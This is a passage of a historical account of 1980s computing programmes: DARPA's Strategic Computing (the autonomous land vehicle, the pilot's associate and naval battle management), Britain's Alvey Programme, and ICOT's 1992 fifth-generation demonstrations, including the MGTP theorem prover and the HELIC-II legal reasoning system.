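Kahn and Cooper disagreed about how research leads to useful machines. Kahn wanted to fund good laboratories to advance the underlying technology, and trusted that applications would follow. He liked to compare research to Lewis and Clark's expedition, since they could not have described the American West before they crossed it. Cooper had to persuade Congress, so he wanted particular products, dates and measures of progress, much like NASA's for the moon landings.

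In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper asked Lynn Conway to rewrite Kahn's draft. Conway, a chip design expert who had just joined DARPA, worked with her colleagues to strengthen the military applications. Kahn then supplied the dates, using estimates he collected from specialists around the country, on the condition that DARPA leave the authors' names off the document.

The final plan, dated 28 October 1983, arranged the work in layers. Shared services such as networks and chip-making were at the bottom. Above them came chips, then new kinds of computer, then "intelligent functions", meaning vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. Near the top were three applications, one for each military service: an autonomous land vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots, and a battle management system for the navy. DARPA set the requirements from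 the top down. For the land vehicle, they went as follows:

1. The vehicle should cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, look over a target and report what it found.
2. To plan its route and avoid obstacles, it would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 of them a second. Expert systems of the day had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.
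3. To see well enough at that speed, it would need computers that carried out 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. Existing machines managed 30 to 40 million.
4. Those computers would have to fit into 15 cubic feet at most, weigh no more than 500 pounds and use less than a kilowatt, so they would need much better chips.

DARPA's method improved on that of JIPDEC, which had listed its speed target and its application targets without connecting them. DARPA's method still involved guesswork, because the figure in the third step depended on how much computing a vision program would need to drive across country, and nobody had written such a program.

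A harder problem was that DARPA started the applications at the same time as the research that was supposed to make them possible, because Cooper needed applications to show Congress. A contractor building the vehicle in 1984 had to begin with whatever computer it could buy, because the new parallel computers did not exist yet. DARPA could probably have counted on the new parts arriving on time only if the research had been less ambitious. Roland and Shiman found that the planners had worked out what to do but had neglected how results would move from one layer to the next.

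### Dissent in 1984

Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, two members of a Defense Science Board panel that reviewed the military uses of the new technology, dissented from its generally favourable report of December 1984. Both had built very large computer systems, Brooks as leader of software development for IBM's System/360 computers and Everett through his work on the air force's computerised air defence system. They doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA claimed. Everett thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. He recommended investing in powerful microcomputers, which commercial competition was already improving.

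A new group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility also objected on moral grounds. Its members thought that research on chips or vision would lead to weapons that chose whom to kill on their own, and they considered AI too unreliable for such decisions.

Most computer scientists accepted the money and kept their doubts about the promises to themselves. One speaker at a 1985 conference called the programme "already a success" because "we've got the money". The funding was new, so nobody had lost a grant to pay for it, and few researchers had a reason to attack the forecasts.

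### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA gave Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, a 42-month, $10.6 million contract to build the land vehicle. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications at DARPA, had asked vision researchers what they could achieve and when, and then "sort of added twenty percent" to their answers. When they objected, he settled on a schedule that they still thought was too hard, though he thought it was too easy.

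The vehicle was a fibreglass box about three metres high on eight wheels, with a video camera at the front. DARPA soon added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first one on the original schedule, perhaps to coincide with congressional budget hearings. For that first run, the vehicle followed a road in four steps:

1. One program took the camera's pictures and looked for the edges of the road, using a method from the University of Maryland.
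2. From the edges it worked out a line of points along the middle of the road.
3. A second program compared these points with the previous set. If they looked plausible, it used them to choose a path. If not, it could make up a set from stored data.
4. A third program compared the chosen path with the vehicle's actual position, which it got from a gyroscopic compass and the turning of the wheels, and corrected the steering.

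The demonstrations became harder each time, and the vehicle passed them:

| Date | What DARPA required | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | One kilometre of fairly straight paved road, at least 75 per cent of it under visual control | 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h; 870 metres under visual control |
| November 1985 | 10 km/h on a straight road, 3 km/h round a sharp curve, a stop at a junction, then a turn and the same course in reverse, all by vision | Passed, though its behaviour was often erratic |
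| November 1987 | A top speed of 20 km/h, an average of 10 km/h, and obstacles to avoid | A top speed of 20 km/h and an average of 14 km/h; it steered round plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |

DARPA claimed that the vehicle drove 100 times faster on its first run than any autonomous vehicle had before. But its top speed in 1987, reached on a road, was a third of the planned 60 kilometres an hour.

Finding the road was much harder than anyone at Martin or DARPA had expected. The vision program's performance varied from day to day with the light. In autumn the low sun glittered on pebbles in the tarmac and caused errors. Tree shadows, asphalt patches and dirt left by heavy vehicles also caused errors. Maryland's first program worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. The second treated the ground as perfectly flat, and the third handled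 hills but not curves. The fourth handled curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

The plan was meant for cases like the fourth program, where better software needed a faster computer from the layer below. But Martin had a demonstration to prepare, so it postponed the program until the second phase of its contract. Under the same pressure, Martin chose methods that would pass the next test even if they were useless elsewhere. One company's software for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so its developers could not test it in a car park.

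DARPA had also intended university groups to try out new vision programs on the vehicle, but it was rarely free. Before the June 1986 demonstration, Martin's engineers ran more than 400 tests in two months, and later that year the engine wore out. The universities used the Unix operating system and sent programs to one another over the ARPANET, DARPA's computer network, but Martin used neither. To test a program, researchers had to adapt it and take it to Denver, where the engineers had little time for experiments that might not help them meet the next deadline.

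DARPA made matters worse by signing the vehicle's builder before the vision researchers, so five of the research groups had no contract when the vehicle made its first run. The programme's managers had reversed their own logic by starting the demonstrations before much of the new technology had a budget.

Carnegie Mellon University, which held two of the vision contracts, asked for its own vehicle, and DARPA eventually paid for a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second, which was too slow for a public show but suited research, because its developers could try risky ideas and let them fail. The university had offered to build two such vans for less than $1.2 million, while the first phase of Martin's programme cost over $13 million. Martin's programme included far more engineering and software, but the difference suggests how much of the money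 went into making demonstrations work.

By 1987 some of the research had reached Martin's vehicle after all. Carnegie Mellon supplied image-processing software and helped install Warp, a parallel computer it had developed with DARPA's money. That summer a team from Hughes, another contractor, used the vehicle for the first cross-country drive in which an autonomous vehicle chose its own route using a digital map and its sensors. It drove around gullies, bushes and rocks.

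DARPA reviewed the project on 6 November 1987, the day after the successful demonstration. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's work but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He said Martin spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques instead of integrating new ones. Kanade's university was building the competing vehicle, so he was not neutral, but the record of the previous three years supports his criticism. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed at $3 million to $4 million a year. Few researchers used it, and the army, its intended customer, had no requirement for a robot vehicle. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

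Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled new technology instead of advancing it, and took money that could have gone directly into research. The cross-country drive is some evidence against this, since the connection between laboratory and vehicle was starting to work when DARPA ended it. But the research continued without the vehicle. Carnegie Mellon's later Navlab-II, based on an army truck, has driven on a highway at 62 miles (about 100 kilometres) an hour. It used neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules and which Strategic Computing had discounted.

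### The pilot's assistant, the navy's planners and the generic expert system

The Pilot's Associate consisted of five expert systems, which dealt with mission planning, the state of the aircraft, outside threats, tactics and communication with the pilot. According to the Good Science Project, an American organisation concerned with research funding, the air force took a close interest from the start and helped design the system. Lockheed and McDonnell, the main contractors, paid half the development costs because they hoped to win a later contract for a new fighter.

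In a simulated flight in March 1988, Lockheed's system found a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when circumstances changed and advised the pilot on how to evade an attack. But it needed 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight, which was too slow to advise a pilot in the air. The developers expected faster parallel computers to make it fast enough. A second demonstration in November 1989 also went well, but the project ended around 1991 without putting the system into service.

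Speech recognition, which the pilot's assistant also needed, came closer to its targets. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that recognised speech as fast as a person spoke, with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Kahn's draft of May 1983 had set a goal of 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit.

Roland and Shiman judged that the navy's battle management work did best of the three applications. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, DARPA and the navy set up a test room next to the real operations centre. It received the same reports but could not affect the fleet. One expert system there tracked which ships were ready and helped to assign them. Experienced officers used each version and told the developers what was wrong with it so that they could improve it.

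This success partly supports Cooper, because an application did guide the work. However, the navy wrote the requirements and wanted the result, while the army had not asked for the land vehicle or helped pay for it. The navy's developers also had to satisfy officers next door, who could tell them every week what was useful, whereas Martin had to satisfy DARPA and the press on a fixed day.

The fourth effort was a general expert system that developers could adapt to any subject. Kahn had hoped for such "generic applications" from the beginning. MYCIN suggested that the idea would work, because its rules were separate from its inference engine and developers could in principle replace the medical rules with rules about aircraft. DARPA hired Feigenbaum's two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build these tools, so he gained government business from the alarm he had helped to raise.

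The developers tried to include every method that AI researchers were using. They planned tools that would reason both backwards from a goal, as MYCIN did, and forwards from the facts, and that would let several programs cooperate by posting partial results in a shared store called a blackboard. Roland and Shiman write that none of these general tools ever became usable in the applications.

Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who succeeded Kahn in 1985, moved the work towards systems for particular tasks. "There's no single universal mechanism for problem solving," he said later. Developers of vision software had learned much the same thing on Martin's test track, where each kind of road needed its own program. These experiences count against the premise behind Feigenbaum's proposed national laboratory, that one technology could collect and apply knowledge of every kind.

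### Less money than planned

Strategic Computing received about three quarters of the money its planners had expected. The first column follows the original schedule, which held spending at $150 million a year from 1986, and the second shows what the programme received.

| Fiscal year | Planned ($ million) | Available ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
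| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

Part of the shortfall in 1985 arose because DARPA transferred its work on radiation-resistant gallium arsenide chips to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. In December 1985 Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. The research offices lost far more than the offices that worked on weapons. Congress also reserved $12 million of the 1986 money for a computing centre at Syracuse University, and DARPA's new leaders preferred other projects, such as anti-tank weapons and an aircraft that would fly into the upper atmosphere.

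These early cuts hurt parallel computing more than AI. During 1986 the budget for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, while AI lost only about $2 million of its $21.5 million. Stephen Squires, who managed the computer designs, protected the groups that were building prototypes and cut nearly everything else in his programme by 86 per cent, including much of the work on software and performance measurement. The missile defence office gave him extra money in return for help with its computing.

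The cuts probably slowed the programme, but they do not explain the failures of the land vehicle or the generic expert system. The vehicle's troubles with sunlight and shadows began in 1985, and DARPA ended its development just as the budget was recovering.

### Jack Schwartz and the turn away from AI

AI lost its protection when Jack Schwartz replaced Amarel in November 1987. Schwartz was a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University who had written sceptically about the prospects of AI before he joined DARPA. He thought expert systems were mostly clever programming. Each one solved its own problem, and he did not think that together they provided a method that would lead to general intelligence.

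Schwartz also thought DARPA should act like a surfer, waiting for a good wave and riding it, and he did not think AI was the next wave. He cut AI funding deeply and moved support towards parallel computing, where prototypes were already running. The land vehicle project ended during his first months in office. His successors kept some AI work going, but machine intelligence was no longer the programme's unifying goal.

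AI researchers complained that Schwartz was abandoning their field after only a few years, when basic research needs decades of steady support. Kahn had made much the same argument in 1983 against Cooper's milestones. But AI's advocates had accepted a plan that promised results by particular dates, and Schwartz could judge them by what they had delivered. The evidence mostly supported him on expert systems, but less so on speech, where measured performance was still improving.

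Strategic Computing's budget peaked in 1988, after which DARPA moved much of the money into a separate programme for high-performance computing. Several federal agencies joined the new programme, and Congress gave it a legal basis in the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991. Its managers replaced the goal of machine intelligence with "grand challenges", large scientific problems such as predicting the climate, which needed fast calculation more than reasoning. Squires headed DARPA's computer systems office from 1991 to 1993. Roland and Shiman describe the change as a reorganization in which the managers kept the strong parts of Strategic Computing, dropped the weak ones and otherwise carried on much as before.

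### The defenders' case

Most people who worked on Strategic Computing believe it made a historic contribution to computing. They can point to machines and services that people used.

Parallel computers are the best example. DARPA supported the Connection Machine, built by a new company called Thinking Machines. Up to 65,536 simple processors carried out the same instruction at once, each on its own piece of data. ICOT's largest machine had 512 processors, though each was far more powerful. DARPA also supported Warp, another parallel machine, which Carnegie Mellon and Intel later reduced to a few chips. Programmers gained experience with large-scale parallel computing on many kinds of problem from these machines. But most users wanted the machines for scientific calculation, and Thinking Machines went bankrupt in 1994. The personal computer soon attracted far more investment than DARPA's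 billion dollars, as Brooks had half expected in 1984.

MOSIS, the chip-making service, probably helped more people. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway had worked out simple, standard rules for designing chips. A student or a small company could follow them and send a design over the network. MOSIS staff combined many designs on one silicon wafer, paid a commercial factory to make it and sent the finished chips back, so each user paid only a small part of the cost. In an early trial, students received working chips within weeks. Strategic Computing expanded the service, but Kahn had approved it in 1979, so it would have existed without the programme or Japan's project.

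Defenders of the AI work usually cite the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which helped the American military plan the movement of troops and equipment during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991. Planners could change a schedule, simulate whether the available ships and aircraft could carry everything, and try again, all much faster than before. DARPA's managers later claimed that DART had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in thirty years. The claim is hard to check because it depends on an estimate of what the movement would have cost with the old methods.

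DART grew out of a later project in which DARPA and an air force laboratory worked directly with military planners, as the developers at Pearl Harbor had done with the fleet. DART did not include the general reasoning machine of the 1983 plan. It scheduled transport, a task the planners already understood well and whose results they could check themselves.

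## The Alvey Programme in Britain, 1982 to 1990

The Department of Industry sent six people to Tokyo in October 1981 to hear JIPDEC present its plan. Reay Atkinson, a senior civil servant, led the group, which included three university professors, a scientist from a Ministry of Defence laboratory and Charles Read, the bankers' researcher who criticised the plan at the conference. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, drew largely on interviews with 61 people and found that the six came home convinced that the Japanese were serious about creating a kind of computing unlike anything then in use.

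The Japanese were inviting foreign academics to join the project. But talks between Fujitsu and the British computer maker ICL, which had nearly collapsed that year, suggested that collaboration would work only in narrow areas agreed between individual companies. Many people in the British industry also thought the Japanese wanted foreign ideas for the benefit of their own companies. The mission therefore favoured copying the Japanese approach, with a national programme of joint research by companies, universities and government laboratories.

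In January 1982 its members and other officials and researchers worked out a first version at a four-day workshop in Abingdon. They proposed spending £250 million over five years on a single field, intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS), a new British name for AI. They concluded that Britain should coordinate its own efforts before considering work with Japan or the rest of Europe.

The programme also had a domestic motive. In September 1981, a month before the conference, a board of the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), which funded university research, planned to cut its spending on microelectronics by a quarter over five years. Laurence Clarke of the British electronics company GEC and David Thomas of SERC decided that the best way to resist the cut was to propose a large national programme, and Clarke later chaired the Abingdon workshop. Like Robert Kahn at DARPA, they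 already wanted the money when the Japanese project gave them an argument for it.

### The committee and its evidence

Industry leaders heard the mission's findings in London at the end of January and asked for an inquiry. Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, agreed to a committee of twelve under John Alvey, a senior technical director at British Telecom who had once placed contracts with defence suppliers. The committee first met in April 1982 and reported in September. Several members came from companies that would later receive the programme's funding, including GEC, Plessey, ICL and the software firm Logica. The committee had no university member until after its first meeting, when it added Roger Needham of Cambridge, who had been on the Tokyo mission.

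The committee said that the Japanese project had prompted its formation, and that the programme it proposed was essential to improving Britain's position in world markets. Its evidence was mostly expert opinion. It listed 115 organisations that had given substantive evidence. Fifty were universities, polytechnics or their computer centres, and many of the others were companies or government laboratories that could expect a share of the funds. Only three large users of computers contributed.

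Keliher found no cost-benefit analysis in the report. One civil servant told him that the committee had asked his division for a paper on markets and economics. The division thought the big companies would do much of the proposed chip research anyway, with their own money or the Ministry of Defence's.

Japan was a real threat in chips. It made about half the world's transistors by the early 1970s, and British firms had since withdrawn from the market for standard chips. But its success there did not show that ICOT could succeed with reasoning machines. The committee also had little idea how much Japan was spending. Keliher puts the project's planned cost at about £700 million. When a peer asked for an up-to-date figure in April 1983, the government had nothing reliable beyond what was in the committee's report. The project eventually cost well under £300 million at any 1980s exchange rate.

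The committee recommended spending about £350 million over five years on four technologies: very-large-scale chips, software engineering (tools and methods for writing reliable programs), the man-machine interface (speech, images, displays and ease of use), and intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS). Large demonstration projects would combine them. The committee rejected a central laboratory like ICOT because it expected companies to refuse technology that others had invented.

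It also dropped the workshop's central idea, that the needs of AI would determine what chips and software to develop. Derek Roberts of GEC argued for chips and Phillip Hughes of Logica for software. The two sides never settled their differences, and both areas got more money, while AI research got slightly less.

| Area (£ million) | Abingdon workshop, January 1982 | Alvey report, September 1982 | Position in June 1987 |
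|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip-design software | 110 | 115 | 132 |
| Software engineering | 30 | 70 | 54 |
| Large demonstrators | 30 | 58 | 43 |
| Man-machine interface | 5 | 44 | 48 |
| IKBS | 30 | 26 | 51 |
| Communications | 8 | 19 | 5 |
| Education, management and other | 37 | 20 | – |
| Total | 250 | 352 | 333 |

The last column comes from Keliher and includes industry's share, which he could only estimate by assuming that companies had matched their grants. It probably also includes money promised but not yet paid, because its public part, £202 million, already equalled the programme's whole public budget.

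### The government's answer

The government took seven months to decide. Margaret Thatcher's ministers had come to office promising to intervene less in industry, and the Treasury was suspicious of support for particular technologies. Treasury officials often applied what they called the red jelly test, in which they replaced the name of the technology in a proposal with "red jelly". If the argument read just as well, they concluded that the department had not made a case for that technology. The Alvey proposals apparently passed. Thatcher also wanted to know whether industry was committed, and she asked Lord Weinstock, the head of GEC, whether he would lend staff to the programme. He agreed after a briefing from one of his managers.

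The main dispute was over how much of the companies' costs the government should pay. The committee had recommended 90 per cent for projects whose results had to be widely shared and 50 per cent for the rest. Treasury officials thought they would do well to hold the average to 60. According to one of them, Thatcher insisted on "fifty or nothing". The government's public reason for rejecting 90 per cent, given in Parliament on 28 April 1983, was that companies paying only a tenth of the cost would have too little commitment to the work (Hansard, 1983).

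Under this rule, the government would pay for all £50 million of university research and half of the £300 million of company research, a total of £200 million, and industry would pay the remaining £150 million. The Department of Industry provided £110 million of the government's share, SERC £50 million and the Ministry of Defence £40 million, all from their existing budgets.

Opposition peers warned that the 50 per cent rule would discourage small firms, and Keliher thought it did. By the end of 1986 the programme had funded 198 projects involving 115 firms. Britain had more than 15,000 software firms at the time.

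### Working together before products exist

Participating firms had to share know-how with their project partners and license their results on reasonable terms to others in the programme. The committee thought rivals would find this easier the further the work was from a product, and that they would still be free to compete when they turned the results into products. People called such research pre-competitive, but the committee never defined the term, and many of Keliher's interviewees did not know what it covered.

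In practice, much of the research was close to the market. Less than three years into the programme, about 40 per cent of the chip and software projects reported that they were exploiting their results well. Keliher took this as a sign that the work had not been pre-competitive, since new technology normally takes several years to reach production. But companies had a reason to give their funders good news, so the true proportion may have been lower.

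Brian Oakley, the head of SERC's staff and a member of the Alvey committee, directed the programme from a new office in the Department of Industry. Thatcher wanted a staff of about five. According to a civil servant, Oakley persuaded the three funding bodies to lend him ten people each, and nobody told her. Four of the programme's eight directors came from GEC, Plessey, ICL and Logica. They sometimes approved projects involving their own companies, although the full board had to agree to anything contentious.

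The work started slowly because lawyers argued for months over who would own the results. In the financial year 1984–85, the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI), as it was by then called, spent only £6.5 million of its £110 million, and it expected to spend £18 million the next year (Hansard, 1985).

These delays partly explain why sources date the programme differently. The dates 1983 to 1988 cover the five-year term that began when Oakley's office opened in June 1983. The dates 1984 to 1990 cover the research, since the office announced its first large joint project in April 1984 and some five-year projects did not start until 1985.

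### Intelligent knowledge-based systems

British AI researchers had received little funding since the Lighthill report of 1973, which put real benefits at least 25 years away. In 1981, before the Tokyo conference, Donald Michie of Edinburgh and the logic programmer Robert Kowalski were lobbying the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC) for a special programme. Georghiou, a member of the team that later evaluated Alvey, writes that researchers invented the name Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems (IKBS) to distance their work from both Lighthill's verdict and the loose label "expert systems".

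David Thomas of SERC directed this part of the programme, following a plan that a largely academic study group had published in August 1983. Estimates of its public cost range from £33 million for projects alone to £43 million with management and shared equipment. Of the £33 million for AI projects, about half (£17 million) went on computer architecture and about a ninth (£4 million) on logic programming, the basis of the Japanese project. The rest went on research systems (about £8 million), demonstrators (£3 million) and making companies aware of the technology (£1 million).

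The programme's largest project, at £16 million, was Flagship, in which ICL, Plessey, Imperial College and Manchester University worked on a new computer architecture. A 1986 newspaper report, *British plan for fifth generation computer*, on the Papers Past site, described the planned machine as capable of conversing in several languages and simulating thought. The government was more careful, telling Parliament in October 1985 that research on computer architecture was unlikely to lead to new products before the end of the decade.

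Someone who worked for Alvey told Keliher that the architecture research was "probably the envy of the world" and that speech research was competitive. The same person admitted that British projects still bought American tools for building expert systems, such as KEE, from Edward Feigenbaum's company IntelliCorp. Some other work only improved existing products. One project refined POPLOG, an AI programming system from Sussex University for which the project's industrial partner already held the worldwide licence.

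### The demonstrators

The large demonstrators were supposed to show that the technologies worked together in practice. Companies submitted 22 proposals. Laurence Clarke, who ran this part of the programme, chose four and later added a fifth, on linking computers from different makers.

The Department of Health and Social Security demonstrator came closest to a classic expert system. ICL, Logica and three universities set out to put the rules on welfare benefits into knowledge bases, so that claimants could use a machine in a library to find out what they were entitled to. The subject suited the method because the rules were already written down, whereas MYCIN's builders had to get theirs from specialists. The team showed part of the system in July 1987, four years into the programme. Some of the department's staff saw it as a threat to their jobs.

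Plessey's speech-driven word processor was the most ambitious, and resembled the voice typewriter in JIPDEC's targets. The plan was for a vocabulary of more than 20,000 words by 1989, twice the Japanese figure. The system had reached 5,000 words by the spring of 1986, but by the following summer Plessey had stopped work. The company said it could not raise the money to continue and lacked both marketing skills and a computer powerful enough to run the system. GEC considered taking over the project.

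GEC's own demonstrator applied knowledge-based methods to designing and making small electrical machinery. Its four main knowledge bases were not yet working together in early 1987. The radio company Racal led another demonstrator, on information for people on the move. It included a program to analyse reports of traffic incidents and write warnings for broadcast.

Georghiou calls the Racal project an important step towards Vodafone, the mobile telephone service that Racal launched in 1985. That seems generous, because two of the other demonstrators started only in late 1984 and early 1985, and a Racal project begun around then could hardly have contributed much to a service that opened in the same period.

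Arnold (1989), a consultant and visiting fellow at Sussex University, still thought the IKBS work had achieved a considerable amount. He found that it had strengthened the academic research community and begun to build AI skills in companies, which had become more willing to try applications. He also saw weaknesses in how the programme's managers had set and carried out their strategy.

### The evaluation

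The DTI and the research council commissioned teams at the universities of Manchester and Sussex to evaluate the programme, which they followed from 1983 to 1990. Their final report was *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy and others, 1991). The teams studied the projects while the work was under way, so they did not have to rely on people's later recollections. But they finished too early to see the results of research that nobody expected to yield products before the end of the decade.

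Georghiou summarises the results as mixed, but says the programme largely met its technical objectives, built up a large community of researchers and set a pattern for joint work between companies and universities. This joint work was a change, since Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalled that before 1981 European industry and universities had very little contact even within one country. Only three of the people Keliher interviewed criticised collaboration. Georghiou also credits Alvey with providing a model for the European programme ESPRIT, but Keliher's account suggests that ESPRIT also influenced Alvey, since the Alvey committee had adapted its plan for chips from an ESPRIT draft.

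The AI projects had more trouble with collaboration. Academics were particularly critical of their industrial partners, and few firms were willing or able to use the results. The rules delayed one project by requiring it to use a British computer instead of an American one that was reportedly much better. Few participants used the programme's electronic mail service, partly because it was hard to learn and handled documents badly. By 1986, about 600 of nearly 2,000 participants had registered, and together they sent about 40 messages a day.

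Alvey helped bring some leading scientists back to Britain, according to Stansell's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*. The committee had wanted 780 more graduates in information technology, but the government's statement in April 1983 did not mention education. Asked again in May, ministers pointed to a separate scheme announced the previous December, with 70 new university posts and 1,000 extra postgraduate places (Hansard, 1983). The evaluators found that projects had difficulty recruiting and keeping staff.

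They were most pessimistic about competitiveness. GEC and Plessey, two of the main participants, were losing ground to foreign rivals, and a series of mergers and takeovers did little to stop their decline. Alvey may still have had some commercial effect, since nobody knows how the firms would have done without it. But the programme met most of its technical objectives without reversing the decline it was supposed to address.

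### Two explanations of the weak commercial effect

In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley conceded that the programme had not yet led to many commercially successful new products. He thought support for research could succeed only where companies had good reason to invest in using the results. In Britain, he argued, many years of high interest rates had discouraged such investment. He thought governments should create better conditions for investment and maintain good communications and education.

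Keliher found causes inside the programme. The committee had set no overall objectives beyond mobilising Britain's strengths, so companies and researchers pursued work they already wanted to do. Large firms directed much of the chip and software research towards defence and telecommunications, where they had safe customers at home. By mid-1987 GEC had been promised or paid nearly £19 million and Plessey nearly £16 million. Academics steered the AI money towards existing or planned university projects.

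The two explanations are compatible, and Plessey's speech project supports both. The company could not raise money, as Oakley would have expected, and it had also taken on a product it did not know how to sell. Oakley had directed the programme and had an interest in blaming the economy. Keliher wrote before the research was finished and relied heavily on anonymous interviews with people who had their own quarrels. Keliher's explanation accounts better for the kind of work firms chose, because high interest rates would discourage investment in any product, not steer so much of the research towards military and telephone customers.

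### The successor

In January 1986 Sir Austin Bide began leading a new committee on what should follow Alvey, backed by the Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' organisation. The Scientist's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* reports that the committee proposed a programme costing $1.5 billion, more than twice Alvey's budget. The government would pay more than half the cost of research and about a quarter of the cost of applications.

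The request for money for applications was a sensible response to Alvey's main weakness. It was probably also the hardest part for ministers to accept, because they had approved Alvey on the understanding that the state would stay out of product development. The politics had also changed. Between 1984 and 1986 the DTI's general budget for supporting innovation fell from £378 million to £280 million. Baker had moved to another post, and Lord Weinstock had lost his influence with Thatcher after GEC fell out with the government.

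European collaboration offered ministers a cheaper alternative, because ESPRIT already paid British firms for similar research. The government had said in October 1985 that it would weigh any successor to Alvey against European plans (Hansard, 1985). It delayed its answer to Bide, and from 1988 it steadily reduced the scale and scope of funding.

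## The 1992 demonstrations and the verdicts on the project

By the summer of 1992, DARPA had dropped machine intelligence as the goal of its computing programme, and the Alvey Programme had ended. ICOT was still following its original three-stage plan. In the first week of June it showed its results at a conference in Tokyo, where visitors could watch programs running on the parallel machines. *International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems 1992 Demonstrations* (1992) lists twenty applications. Seven helped engineers design chips and three dealt with language, but none translated text or recognised speech.

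### The prototype and its speed

The planners had wanted a prototype with a thousand processors. ICOT described the parallel inference machine (PIM) as having about 1,000, but that was the combined total of its five models, which had 1,056 processors at their maximum sizes. The largest single machine had 512.

Mark Stickel, an American researcher in theorem proving, spent nine months at ICOT between 1990 and 1992. In *Report on ICOT* (1992), he wrote that the laboratory had reached its goal of 100 million LIPS. Feigenbaum and colleagues, who evaluated the project in its eleventh year, reported 150 million. Both figures are at the low end of the target range set in 1981. ICOT's own figure of 250 million for the full PIM/p was a theoretical upper limit.

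The Swedish logic programmer Sten-Åke Tärnlund thought the project had exceeded its target, but he wrote in his *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that "these LIPS may not quite be the original LIPS". He was probably referring to the change of language from Prolog to KL1.

### A theorem prover that solved open problems

ICOT's strongest result came from its Model Generation Theorem Prover (MGTP). The program applies rules to known facts, and when a rule allows several conclusions, it splits the problem into cases. Suppose someone asks whether there is a 3-by-3 multiplication table in which 1, 2 and 3 each appear once in every row and column, and each number times itself gives itself. A program like MGTP would work roughly as follows:

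1. The last condition fixes three entries: 1 × 1 = 1, 2 × 2 = 2 and 3 × 3 = 3.
2. The entry for 1 × 2 must be 1, 2 or 3, so the program creates three cases, which it can send to three processors.
3. If the entry is 1, the first row contains 1 twice. If it is 2, the second column contains 2 twice. The program drops both cases.
4. If the entry is 3, the remaining entries follow one by one, and the table is complete.

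If all three cases had ended in a contradiction, the program would have proved that no such table exists. Mathematicians call a table that meets the row and column condition a quasigroup. For larger tables with more complicated conditions, they often did not know whether one existed, and there were far too many cases to check by hand. Fujita and colleagues used MGTP on seven such problems, several of which nobody had solved before (*Automatic Generation of Some Results in Finite Algebra*, 1993).

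According to Stickel, a PIM with 256 processors solved one of the open problems in three hours, and a single processor of the same power would have needed a month. Hasegawa (1994), in *Parallel Theorem-Proving System*, reported that MGTP ran more than 200 times faster on 256 processors than on one. At that rate, the three-hour run would have taken one processor at least 25 days. The speedup was this large because each case contained only definite facts. The cases shared no variables, so the processors seldom had to communicate, and ICOT avoided the trouble it had when it tried to run Prolog in parallel.

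Stickel, who admired the work and had contributed ideas to it, called this version of MGTP a niche prover. It suited problems that split into many cases with definite facts. ICOT wrote a second version for other problems, but it was considerably slower because it had to match formulas containing variables with its own routine in KL1. *Report on ANU/ICOT Cooperation* shows that the quasigroup results came from a collaboration with the Australian National University, which had its own program, Finder. We cannot tell from the comparison with a single PIM processor how long the best program on an ordinary computer would have taken.

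### Legal reasoning about Mary and Bill

HELIC-II applied criminal law to particular cases. ICOT's notes for the demonstration, *A Parallel Legal Reasoning System*, work through one example. On a cold winter day, Mary, who is very poor, abandons her four-month-old son Tom on the street. Bill finds Tom and starts driving him to the police station, but has an accident that injures Tom. Bill believes Tom is dead and leaves him on the street, where Tom freezes to death.

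To decide whether Bill is guilty of manslaughter, HELIC-II combined two programs, one for statutes and one for old cases:

1. The statute program has a rule for Article 210 of the penal code. A person commits manslaughter by negligence if that person acts negligently and the action causes someone else's death.
2. The facts include Bill's action and Tom's death, but no statute settles whether Bill was negligent.
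3. The case program searches for similar cases and finds one in which Jane left Ken, who had fainted. She had not checked his condition and did not intend his death, and one side argued that she had been negligent.
4. The program matches Jane with Bill and Ken with Tom, and concludes that Bill left Tom by negligence.
5. The statute program adds this conclusion to the facts and can now apply Article 210.

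Because lawyers disagree, HELIC-II could also work through opposing arguments without mixing their conclusions. It explained its results in sentences and with a diagram of its reasoning, much as MYCIN could show a doctor the rule that led it to ask a question.

The search ran more than 50 times faster on 64 processors than on one. But people had already written both cases in the program's notation and chosen which facts to include, which is a large part of a lawyer's work. Shunichi Uchida, who managed research at ICOT, thought the demonstration had revealed uses for the technology that nobody had expected at the start. He also conceded in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994) that the ultimate goal of the research was still very far away.

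### Databases, proteins and chips

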